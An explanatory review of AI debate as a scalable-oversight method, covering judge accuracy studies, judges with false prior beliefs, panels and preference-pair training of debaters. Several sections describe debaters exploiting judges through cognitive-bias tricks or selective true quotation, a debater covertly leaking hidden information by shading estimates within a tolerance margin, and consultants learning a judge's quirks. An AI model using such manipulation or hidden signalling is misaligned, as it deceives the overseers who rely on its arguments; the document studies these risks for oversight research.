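Elasky and colleagues agreed that this was a weakness and calculated how much of the gain it could explain. A judge that guessed at random, but accepted answers as often as the Qwen judge did, would score 49.8 in debate and 48.7 in consultancy, which accounts for about one point of the 14. They also found that debate improved ordinary accuracy by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus, though these gains are smaller than the headline figures.

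The second objection was that this wasn't really debate. The critic may agree with the proposer and has no reason to mislead the judge, so the commenter called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" and wanted a test with opponents trying to win. The researchers accepted that their version was collaborative and planned to train models on both collaborative and adversarial debate. In their collaborative scheme, a proposer and critic who disagreed would receive opposite rewards. If they agreed, they would receive nothing when right and be penalized when wrong.

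This objection is hard to answer without training the models. A critic that reports its honest opinion can help a judge just because it is more capable than the judge. The original argument for debate concerns models that learn to say whatever wins, and these experiments don't test whether the judge could handle such models.

Another reader pointed out that the proposer, critic and judge always came from the same family of models. Models from the same family may interpret one another's arguments unusually well, which would make the critic more helpful, or they may share blind spots, which would leave some wrong answers undetected. The researchers thought shared blind spots were more likely and said they would test mixed families. If they are right, more training data would reinforce the errors that remain after debate.

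In June 2026, the researchers added olympiad-style mathematics problems, using the three pairs that had worked on code.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Single critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

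Debate improved significantly on consultancy for the first two pairs, including gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code. The researchers therefore count five successes among eight combinations of models and tasks. But consultancy was a poor baseline here, because the proposer's explanations led judges to accept too many wrong answers. Only the larger Qwen pair did better with debate than when the judge saw only the answer. The smaller Qwen judge did five points worse with debate, so a developer using that pair would have got better labels by showing the judge no arguments.

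Scoring these solutions by their final answers is also a problem. In the first version of the post, Elasky and colleagues had called mathematics with a single final answer a poor test of debate, because their models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, even on recent olympiad problems that the models were unlikely to have memorized. If a critic exposes such a step and the judge rejects the solution, the scoring counts the verdict as an error. The researchers suggested grading each step against a rubric instead, but the June results still depend on the final answer.

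## Human and AI judges who start with a mistaken belief

If most judges share a mistaken belief about a question, a model trained on their verdicts can learn the mistake. Judges usually have no opinion about a computer program before reading it, but many may hold the same wrong opinion about epidemics or nuclear fusion. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists prior beliefs, limited attention and cognitive biases among the sources of systematic human error in a training signal. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 29% of the failed debates involved a dishonest debater appealing to a judge's false intuition.

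### Ten developments that few people know about

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct judges who start out wrong. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. For each topic, they wrote one true and one false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements that fit them.

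One topic is supersonic aircraft. The true general statement is that people have built aircraft that fly at or above the speed of sound, and the false one is that nobody has managed this reliably. A specific question is about US policy in the 1970s. The correct answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The wrong answer is that it paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unviable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to choose the wrong answer.

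Participants first chose between the two general statements, which showed whether they started with a true or a false belief. They then answered the specific question and rated their confidence. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they answered again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds. They could use at most 100 words per turn and did not know what the judge believed. The consultant was also Opus 4.5 and defended an assigned answer. The debaters had no hidden text, so their advantage over human judges was their knowledge and skill at arguing. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 judgments by AI models.

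| Human judges | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Assigned consultancy, all | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Assigned consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Assigned consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

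The gain from debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), and consultancy made no significant difference. But before either group had read any arguments, the debate group scored ten points lower than the consultancy group. People who know little about a topic are partly guessing, and a group that happens to guess badly the first time is likely to do better the second time. The final scores were only 8.9 points apart, with a standard error of about 7.6, so they don't establish on their own that debate worked better than consultancy.

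Two other groups in the experiment strengthen the evidence that debate helps. They also read a debate and answered alone before a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 in the other, though neither gain was significant on its own. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people changing from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 doing the reverse. About ten points is therefore a safer estimate of the improvement than the 16 points in the first group.

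In the combined figures, 143 people started with a false general belief, and debate raised their accuracy from 28% to 44%. They still chose the wrong answer 56% of the time, so a developer who used their verdicts as rewards would have rewarded the false answer more often than the true one.

Judges became more confident after both debate and consultancy. Their confidence rose more in consultancy, from 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy did not improve. After a debate, confident verdicts were more likely to be correct. In a sample that combined debate judges with people from the discussion groups, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% for judgments made with at least 85% confidence. Only 28% of judgments met that threshold.

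The questions tested only a narrow kind of mistake, because the false position in all ten topics denies that something exists or that scientists have made progress on it. An honest debater can therefore name the thing. In the supersonic debate, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976, while its opponent had to argue that nobody can ban an aircraft that doesn't work. The results show that debate can inform people who hadn't heard of a development, but not that it can talk people out of believing in something that doesn't exist. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

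#### Did the correction carry over to other questions?

Carro and colleagues also asked whether a debate about one question would help judges with another question on the same topic. After reading about the supersonic ban, for example, a participant might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The 89 participants in this condition answered 50.6% of questions correctly before the debate and 58.4% of different questions correctly afterwards.

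The researchers conclude that the benefit transfers, but their statistics don't establish this. They tested the final 58.4% against the 50% expected from guessing and got a *p*-value of 1.0 after correcting for multiple tests. Without the correction, it would be about 0.14, still not significant. Their argument for transfer is that these judges did about as well as those who answered the question that had just been debated. The difference between the groups was less than one point, but its confidence interval runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is compatible with anything from no transfer to complete transfer.

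Some transfer would be unsurprising, because the debaters had to argue in line with the general statements. A debate about the ban was therefore also a debate about whether supersonic aircraft existed, and a judge who learned about Concorde could use that knowledge directly to answer the question about the crash.

### People with stronger opinions

The participants in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* knew the subject better and had firmer views. Salman Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued with access to relevant sources, and the judges could ask questions. The study included 448 debates and 448 assigned consultancies.

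Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. This agrees with Carro and colleagues' finding that people improved after hearing both sides but not after hearing an adviser who was wrong half the time.

The two studies seem to disagree about who benefits. Rahman and colleagues report a greater improvement for judges with mainstream beliefs (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points), measuring improvement as debate's lead over consultancy. That lead was not statistically significant for the sceptics (*p* = 0.2). Debate itself raised accuracy by 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptics. The difference between the groups comes from consultancy, which lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5.0.

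The sceptics were also almost as accurate as mainstream judges before a debate, getting 62.0% of the claims right compared with 64.2%. In Carro and colleagues' debate group, people with the false general belief started 42 points behind. The COVID-19 study therefore shows that debate works about equally well for people with different outlooks, but it is a weaker test of whether debate can overcome a belief that leads directly to the wrong answer.

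The consultancies also suggest that, without an opponent, true answers persuade people more often than false ones. When the judge started out wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, the judge ended up with the right answer 75% of the time. When the judge started out right and the consultant argued for a wrong answer, the judge gave up the right answer 51% of the time.

Judges were overconfident after both protocols, and more so after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than this baseline after a debate and much worse after a consultancy. The final conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial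 Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

#### Believing that the model is usually right

A judge can also start with a belief about the adviser. Participants in the four-question experiment by Recchia and colleagues knew that the model was usually right. This belief is reasonable but can make the model's errors harder to notice. In a second study, participants with the same belief read long answers by GPT-4 and researched them online. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

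Looking for evidence therefore did not protect people from a mistake they had already read. Recchia and colleagues suspected confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what people already believe. This matches Carro and colleagues' experiment, where people in consultancy also heard one side and became more confident without becoming more accurate.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because successful participants answered what they knew and otherwise believed the model. That strategy works well as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it gives them no way to catch the model's errors on questions they can't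 answer themselves.

### Arguments written to exploit a bias

In the experiments above, the models tried to win but were not told to use particular psychological tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) told one side in each debate to use such a trick. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and the judge had not read the story.

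For each of four stories, the researchers generated an ordinary debate and 16 altered versions, giving 68 debates in total. In each altered version, they rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: repeating an early point to anchor the judge's view, adding length, adding professional jargon, or using logical fallacies. Half of the alterations favoured the side accusing the culprit and half favoured the other side, so the researchers could separate the effect of the trick from the effect of being right. They analysed the verdicts of 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

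On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002). A side with an even chance of winning would win about 59% of the time if only that side used a trick. The estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment can't show which of them works.

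The way the researchers selected altered debates affects how much we can conclude about debate from this result. They kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulated side and moved none away from it. This makes the average effect larger than it would be for tricks chosen at random, though training on judges' verdicts would also select for successful tricks.

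Second, the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent was still replying to the original arguments and could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. Exposing such tricks is the opponent's main job in a debate, so the experiment measures how people react when nobody objects to them. Stronger debaters might remove much of the effect, but they might also learn better tricks.

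This is consistent with the gains in the other two human studies, because a debate can make judges more accurate on average and still reward a debater for manipulating them. Judge accuracy measures only the first effect, but a model in training would respond to both.

### AI judges asked the same questions

Carro and colleagues had eight AI models judge the debates about unfamiliar discoveries. The models mostly had the right answers before the debates, so there were more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to correct.

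| AI judge, with no assigned belief | Right before debate | Right after debate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's drop was not quite significant, but its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (*p* = 0.041). All three small open-source models did worse after a debate, though only Gemma's drop was significant, and its final accuracy was no better than chance.

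Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when the capability gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters, and the open-source models too far behind them. The result for GPT-5.2 is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because GPT-5.2 is newer and generally more capable than Claude Sonnet 4 and so was probably even closer to the debaters. The researchers call their explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.

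The title's contrast between people and weaker AI models is about whether debate improves their accuracy, not how accurate they are afterwards. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 79%, while people's rose to about 59%. A developer labelling these questions would get better labels from Claude Sonnet 4 than from people, and still better ones if the model didn't see a debate. But the model's advantage comes from facts it learned in training, and would disappear on questions whose answers it didn't know.

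#### Beliefs given by instruction

The researchers gave AI judges a correct or mistaken belief by putting either the true or the false general statement into their instructions. Before any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 91% of the specific questions correctly when given the true statement and 13% when given the false one.

Debate made this judge follow its assigned belief slightly more closely. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. In a debate, the judge can always find support for its assigned belief, but a consultant sometimes presents only the opposing case.

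Other models reacted differently. When given the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Each judge had instructions to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The results may therefore show how each model weighed these instructions rather than how it revises a belief.

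Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges human-like profiles and beliefs, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without profiles and 70.1% for people. In Carro and colleagues' study, by contrast, assigned beliefs lowered the models' accuracy to roughly the human level. Carro and colleagues think the difference may depend on how strongly the assigned beliefs override a model's own knowledge. They also describe their finding that ordinary AI judges beat people as consistent with Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, but that study's AI judges without profiles did no better than people.

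### Whether several judges would do better

A developer could ask several judges and take a vote. If each judge has the same probability *p* of being right and their errors are independent, the probability that a majority of three is right is

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = p^2(3-2p)$$

This is above *p* when *p* is more than one half and below it when *p* is less than one half. The general result is the Condorcet jury theorem. *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* explains that enlarging a panel whose members are usually wrong makes it more likely to be wrong.

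Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and later combined each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains from before to after the debate are significant (*p* = 0.028), but the researchers report no test of whether voting beat a single judge.

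Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the improvement from voting. Individual judges were right about 58.6% of the time after a debate. For a majority of three such judges, the formula gives 62.8%, almost exactly the observed result. People who started with a false general belief were right 44% of the time individually, for which the formula gives 41%. Groups in which most members had started with the false belief scored 41.7%. Voting therefore improved the verdicts when most judges were right and slightly worsened them when most were wrong.

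Adding discussion did not clearly improve accuracy further. When small groups read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, their confidence rose but their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, each person discussed the question with two AI models defending opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

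#### Panels of AI models

The AI panels had three or seven judges, some with the true belief in their instructions and some with the false one. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting after a debate produced no significant improvement, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

Discussion could make these panels less accurate. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came mainly from panels in which two of the three members had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. In consensus discussions, 54% of judges holding the minority view changed their answers, compared with 5% of those in the majority.

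Correct judges also changed their answers more often than mistaken ones. In panels of three identical models that did not have to reach a consensus, 25.8% of judges in a correct minority abandoned the right answer, while 17.7% of those in a mistaken minority adopted it. The researchers suggest that wrong views may have been more persuasive in these discussions, or that the models held more firmly to the false instructions than to the true ones.

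In panels of seven drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006), while accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven identical models. The mixed panels also had different demographic profiles in their instructions, so the improvement could come from the models, the profiles or both. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels, although voting needs less computation than discussion and worked at least as well elsewhere in the experiment.

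Mixed panels may not help either. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested panels of AI judges for four biases, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to follow the majority. Debate among the judges amplified these biases.

### When a debater can predict the judge's mistakes

A trained debater might look for the claims judges are most likely to get wrong, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares to finding a bug in the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

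The danger is greatest in debates that break a question into smaller claims. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on most small claims but only 40% of the time on claims that sound alarming. A dishonest debater that can steer the dispute to an alarming claim will usually win, even if such claims are rare. An experiment that sampled claims at random might never reveal this weakness.

If the judges' errors on each claim are independent, a majority of seven would be right 97% of the time on an ordinary claim but only 29% of the time on an alarming one. If four of the seven were not fooled by alarming language and kept their 80% accuracy, the majority would be right about 79% of the time on alarming claims, even though the other three would still usually be wrong. Diversity helps here because most of the panel doesn't share the weakness. Adding more judges who do share it would lower the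 majority's accuracy again.

The AI panel results fit this reasoning, since voting did not correct the error when the panel consisted of copies of one model with the same false belief. But Carro and colleagues' debaters defended assigned statements and could not search for the panel's weak points, so the experiment did not test how well a diverse panel would perform against a debater trained to find them.

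#### Correct verdicts can still leave room for manipulation

Even a judge who always reaches the right verdict may pick up other beliefs from a debate, which a debater chose to encourage for its own purposes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this problem mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. For example, a debater arguing correctly that a drug works could take all its evidence from one manufacturer's trials. The verdict would be right and every statement true, but the judge might end up thinking too highly of that company.

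In their model, a debater has a task objective, which is to win, and a hidden objective. It chooses whatever strategy best serves both while keeping its chance of winning above some acceptable level. Holland and colleagues apply this to the cross-examination protocol from the work on doubly-efficient debate. One debater, A, makes a claim about the result of a long computation that involves chance, and the debate proceeds as follows:

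1. At each step, A estimates the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1.
2. The cross-examiner, B, either accepts the estimate or stops the debate to challenge it.
3. If B challenges it, the judge samples that step many times and makes its own estimate.
4. A loses if the two estimates differ by at least a fixed margin.

The judge needs this margin because its own estimate is based on a sample. But the margin also lets A bias its estimates slightly without being punished or changing who wins. To reveal the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question, A can make every estimate slightly too high for "yes" and slightly too low for "no". Each step reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of steps until it reveals the whole answer.

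A panel would not remove this freedom, because every member would read the same shaded estimates or the same one-sided selection of true evidence. Holland and colleagues instead propose that the cross-examiner look for small discrepancies that persist across a sliding window of steps. This makes steady shading harder to hide but gives the judge more work, and it limits only the kind of disclosure they studied.

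## Training debaters and consultants on preference pairs

None of the experiments described so far used verdicts to train the models that argued. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive drafts but started each new debate with the same model. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Anthropic and New York University trained models to win.

### A first attempt with Claude 2

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan describes training versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The debater wrote one argument for each answer without seeing the other argument, because earlier Anthropic models had failed to engage with an opponent over several rounds.

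Radhakrishnan trained the debater, a version of Claude 2, with reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs. The winning argument received a reward equal to the gap between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, and the losing argument received the negative of that gap. He also trained the judge, another version of Claude 2, on the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and tested both models on 500 others.

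Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge given no arguments stayed at about 67%. But each version of the judge was scored on its average accuracy across all the debaters, so the gain mostly reflects the judge's training. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' Elo ratings and judge accuracy.

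Before the judge was trained, the debater learned the stylistic trick of opening its case for a wrong answer by conceding that the other answer might seem correct "at first glance". Training the judge alongside the debater solved this problem, but doing so requires questions with known answers.

In one published transcript, a strong debater supported a wrong answer entirely with quotations that the software verified. The question is where a character takes his companion, and the correct answer is a prison. The debater argued for a time machine factory, and its quotations included a remark about an "assembly area". The software marked the main quotation in the case for the prison as unverified.

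### Turning speeches into pairs

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael at New York University used preference pairs to train debaters and consultants. They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate 2,574 speeches by human debaters and GPT-4 Turbo. They trained a separate consultant the same way on 2,530 speeches by consultants.

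Their debates had two turns. Both debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, then both wrote replies. To create preference pairs, the researchers chose one debater as the target and had it write two versions of every speech:

1. The target writes two opening statements, and its opponent writes one.
2. The software creates two debates, each with one of the target's openings and the same opening from the opponent.
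3. In each debate, the target writes two replies, and the opponent writes one.
4. The judge reads the four resulting transcripts and gives the probability that the target's answer is correct.
5. Each reply gets the score of its own transcript, and each opening gets the average of the two transcripts that contain it.

| Invented example | Judge's confidence after each reply | Score of the opening |
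|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 70% and 50% | 60% |
| Opening B | 40% and 30% | 35% |

This debate yields three pairs. Opening A is preferred to opening B, and within each branch the higher-scoring reply is preferred. The researchers did this for both sides of 1,252 questions, which gave 1,252 × 2 × 3 = 7,512 pairs. After training on these pairs, they sampled another 7,512 from the improved model. They then trained again on both sets combined, starting from the model trained only to imitate speeches.

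Ordinary DPO would treat the three pairs in the example alike, although the judge barely distinguished between the replies that followed opening B. Arnesen and colleagues therefore turned the scores into a target probability:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\left(\gamma\,[\,r(y_0) - r(y_1)\,]\right)$$

Here *r* is a speech's score and γ sets how much a difference in scores matters. With γ = 7, the value used for debate, the 25-point gap between the openings gives a target of 85%, and the 10-point gap between the last two replies gives 67%. Training adjusts the model until the σ term in the DPO formula matches the target. A near tie has a target close to 50%, so it changes the model little. The researchers also added a small term that trains the model to imitate the preferred speech.

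To test this change, they trained models for one round with different scoring rules. The model trained with the logarithm of the judge's confidence won 67% of debates against one trained with ordinary DPO, and the model trained with the log-odds won 71%. Using the confidence directly worked slightly better than either.

### A judge that does not simply agree

Before the consultants had any preference training, an ordinary GPT-4 Turbo judge sided with them 72% of the time, although half were defending wrong answers. A consultant trained against such a judge could do well by exploiting its tendency to agree, which would make debate look better by comparison.

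Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained the judge on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, using the verdicts of the people who had judged them in earlier studies. They also began measuring the judge's confidence by the probability it gave each debater's name when announcing the winner, because asking it to write down a percentage had produced overconfident answers. The new judge was more accurate, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

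About 10% of the human verdicts were wrong, so the judge may have learned some human mistakes. But its training included no answer key and no speeches by the models it would later judge, and it stayed fixed while they learned to persuade it. It was also far more capable than the 8B debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story.

### Three kinds of consultancy

If debate beats assigned consultancy, the cause could be that the debate judge hears both sides, compares them directly or reads the replies. Arnesen and colleagues used three baselines to separate these possible causes.

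Single consultancy is assigned consultancy in which the judge can't ask questions. The consultant gives two speeches for its answer.

Ensembled consultancy runs two single consultancies, one for each answer, and averages the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives 80% to the correct answer after hearing the case for it, and 70% to the wrong answer after hearing the case for that one. In single consultancy, the judge would accept whichever answer the consultant argued for and be right half the time. In ensembled consultancy, the judge's probabilities for the correct answer are 80% and 30%, which average to 55%, so the judge picks the correct answer. Comparing this baseline with single consultancy isolates the value of having evidence for both answers.

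Double consultancy puts both consultants' speeches in one transcript. Its lead over ensembled consultancy measures the value of comparing the two cases side by side. The difference between double consultancy and debate arises because debaters can read each other's speeches as they write and have trained against an opponent. All three baselines use the same consultant, trained only to win at single consultancy.

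### Results before and after training

The researchers tested models saved at different points in training on 433 new questions.

| | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Debater's win rate against the other saved models | 31% | 67% |
| Consultant's success rate with the judge | 36% | 50% to 52% |
| Judge accuracy in debate | – | 4 points higher (*p* < 10⁻⁶) |
| Judge accuracy in consultancy | – | No higher |

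The fully trained debater also beat the original one in 82.5% of their debates. Both kinds of training therefore made models more persuasive, but only debate training made the judge more accurate.

The four-point gain has a very small *p*-value, presumably because the test pools many debates about the same questions. With only one verdict on each of the 433 questions, an accuracy of 77% would have a standard error of about two points, so two such runs could not establish a four-point difference this firmly. Pooling reduces the noise from individual debates, but it does less to show whether the gain would carry over to new stories.

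The consultancy result is worse than it looks. One can estimate the rate of false acceptance, *a<sub>I</sub>*, from the consultant's success rate and the judge's accuracy:

$$a_I = \text{success rate} - \text{accuracy} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Judge accuracy in single consultancy averaged 68% over the saved models. If it stayed at that level while the consultant's success rate rose from 36% to 50%, then the judge went from accepting about 18% of wrong answers to 32%, and from accepting 54% of correct answers to 68%. Wrong answers would have grown from 25% to 32% of everything the judge accepted. Accuracy would not reflect this change because the judge would also have accepted more correct answers.

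### Where debate's advantage came from

The next table shows judge accuracy averaged over the saved models. Easy questions are those on which the debater chose to defend the correct answer before preference training, which it did 66% of the time.

| Protocol | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
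| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate led single consultancy by nine points, and seven of those points remain when neither side can see the other's speeches. Most of the benefit therefore came from the judge hearing and comparing two cases. Debate was almost level with double consultancy on easy questions and led it by 3.7 points on hard ones, or about five questions out of roughly 147. Stronger debaters produced more accurate verdicts, and this trend was statistically significant on both easy and hard questions.

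The debaters' replies did little to help the judge. When the researchers trained another model to debate with only an opening statement, the judge was just as accurate as in two-turn debates. Either the debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge ignored their refutations.

A published debate between copies of the fully trained model suggests that the refutations were at least partly to blame. The debaters disagree about why a family is travelling together. One says they are missionaries who want to colonize planets, and the other says they hope to make money. Both begin their second speeches by saying the opponent's argument "is based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. A debater could say this just as easily when defending a wrong answer as a right one, so it can't help the judge choose between them.

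The one-turn debates are also the best evidence that training against an opponent matters. With only opening statements, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, so the models differ only in how they were trained. At the start of training, judges were equally accurate with both. In the second half, they were more accurate with every saved debater than with any saved consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant.

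During training, debaters increased the number of words they quoted from the story by 96%, while consultants reduced theirs by 70%, though this drop was barely statistically significant. By the end, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first. A consultant can still persuade the judge this way because no opponent presents a better-supported case.

Debaters' skills also transferred better than consultants' to a judge they hadn't trained against. When an ordinary GPT-4o judged the same models, debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The lower correlation suggests that consultants had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

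### What the pairs teach

Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so no pair teaches the model that one answer is better than another. In half of the pairs (3,756 of 7,512), that answer is wrong, and the preferred speech is the one that misled the judge more.

Suppose the target has to argue that the alien ship wants to deliver its passengers to bounty hunters. One draft invents a scene with bounty hunters, and the software flags the false quotation. The other draft accurately quotes the ship's worry about displeasing its masters but leaves out who those masters are. If the judge finds the second draft more convincing, training makes selective quotation more likely.

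Training debaters to win can favor correct answers only indirectly, when a habit that wins debates helps the side with the correct answer more than the other side. Quoting more of the story is probably such a habit, because most stories contain better evidence for the correct answer. Arnesen and colleagues point out that rewarding a trick that works equally well for true and false claims should not improve judge accuracy. The four-point gain is therefore evidence that debaters learned something more useful than tricks. But the gain may depend on having a task where a short quotation can settle the question, the only kind the researchers tested.

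Whether higher judge accuracy is enough depends on how developers use the model. It is enough if they hold a debate about every question and adopt the verdict. Here the verdicts were right 77% of the time, while the debater's own choice of side was right 66% of the time. The judge was therefore not simply adopting the debater's choice, although the debater had no training in answering questions.

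If users will put questions to the model directly, its own accuracy matters as well as the judge's. The researchers let the model choose a side only to sort the questions by difficulty, and they did this with the version from before preference training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether learning to debate made the model better at answering questions.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk given a month after the paper appeared, Michael (2024) acknowledged that debate had made supervisors more accurate, but the goal was to use it to make the models more accurate. He said researchers had barely explored how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that pushes a model in the right direction. When a listener asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to manipulate, he replied that supervisors would have to rely on the other debater to point out manipulation,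 and that the judge could also refuse to believe debaters who broke rules of good faith.

A model trained without an opponent can become more convincing without becoming more correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about grade-school mathematics problems. The judge passed 94% of answers after training, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

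The experiments with Claude 2 and Llama 3 are now mainly of historical interest. Studies from 2026 train the model that gives the answer and check whether its answers improve. Wells and colleagues (2026) note in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* that earlier published work had not trained debaters that could choose their own position, and they mainly measure the accuracy of the proposer's answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind also stop assigning sides and measure answer accuracy. Preference training can make the same change if each preference pair contains two answers instead of two speeches for one answer.

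## Training a model on labels and preferences that debates produce

Arnesen and colleagues used debates to train models to argue. Developers can also use debates to produce labelled or preferred answers, then train a model on those to improve its direct answers to questions.

Two of the three pipelines below come from research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who supervise a model more capable than themselves. The strong model often becomes more accurate than its labels, because it already has a lot of knowledge about the subject and the labels only need to bring it out.

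### Labels from a weak model that reads both sides

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, tried this on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They paired each question with one right and one wrong answer, and a model had to mark each answer as right or wrong. The pipeline ran as follows:

1. Two copies of Qwen-7B each write an explanation, one arguing that the answer is right and the other that it is wrong.
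2. Each copy reads the other's explanation and revises its own. They do this twice, which makes three rounds in total.
3. A much smaller model, Qwen-1.8B, reads the latest explanation from each side and labels the answer.
4. The researchers sample 2,500 answers that it labelled right and 2,500 that it labelled wrong.
5. Another copy of Qwen-7B trains on these 5,000 labels.

| Help given to the weak model | Accuracy of the weak model | Accuracy of the strong model after training |
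|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |
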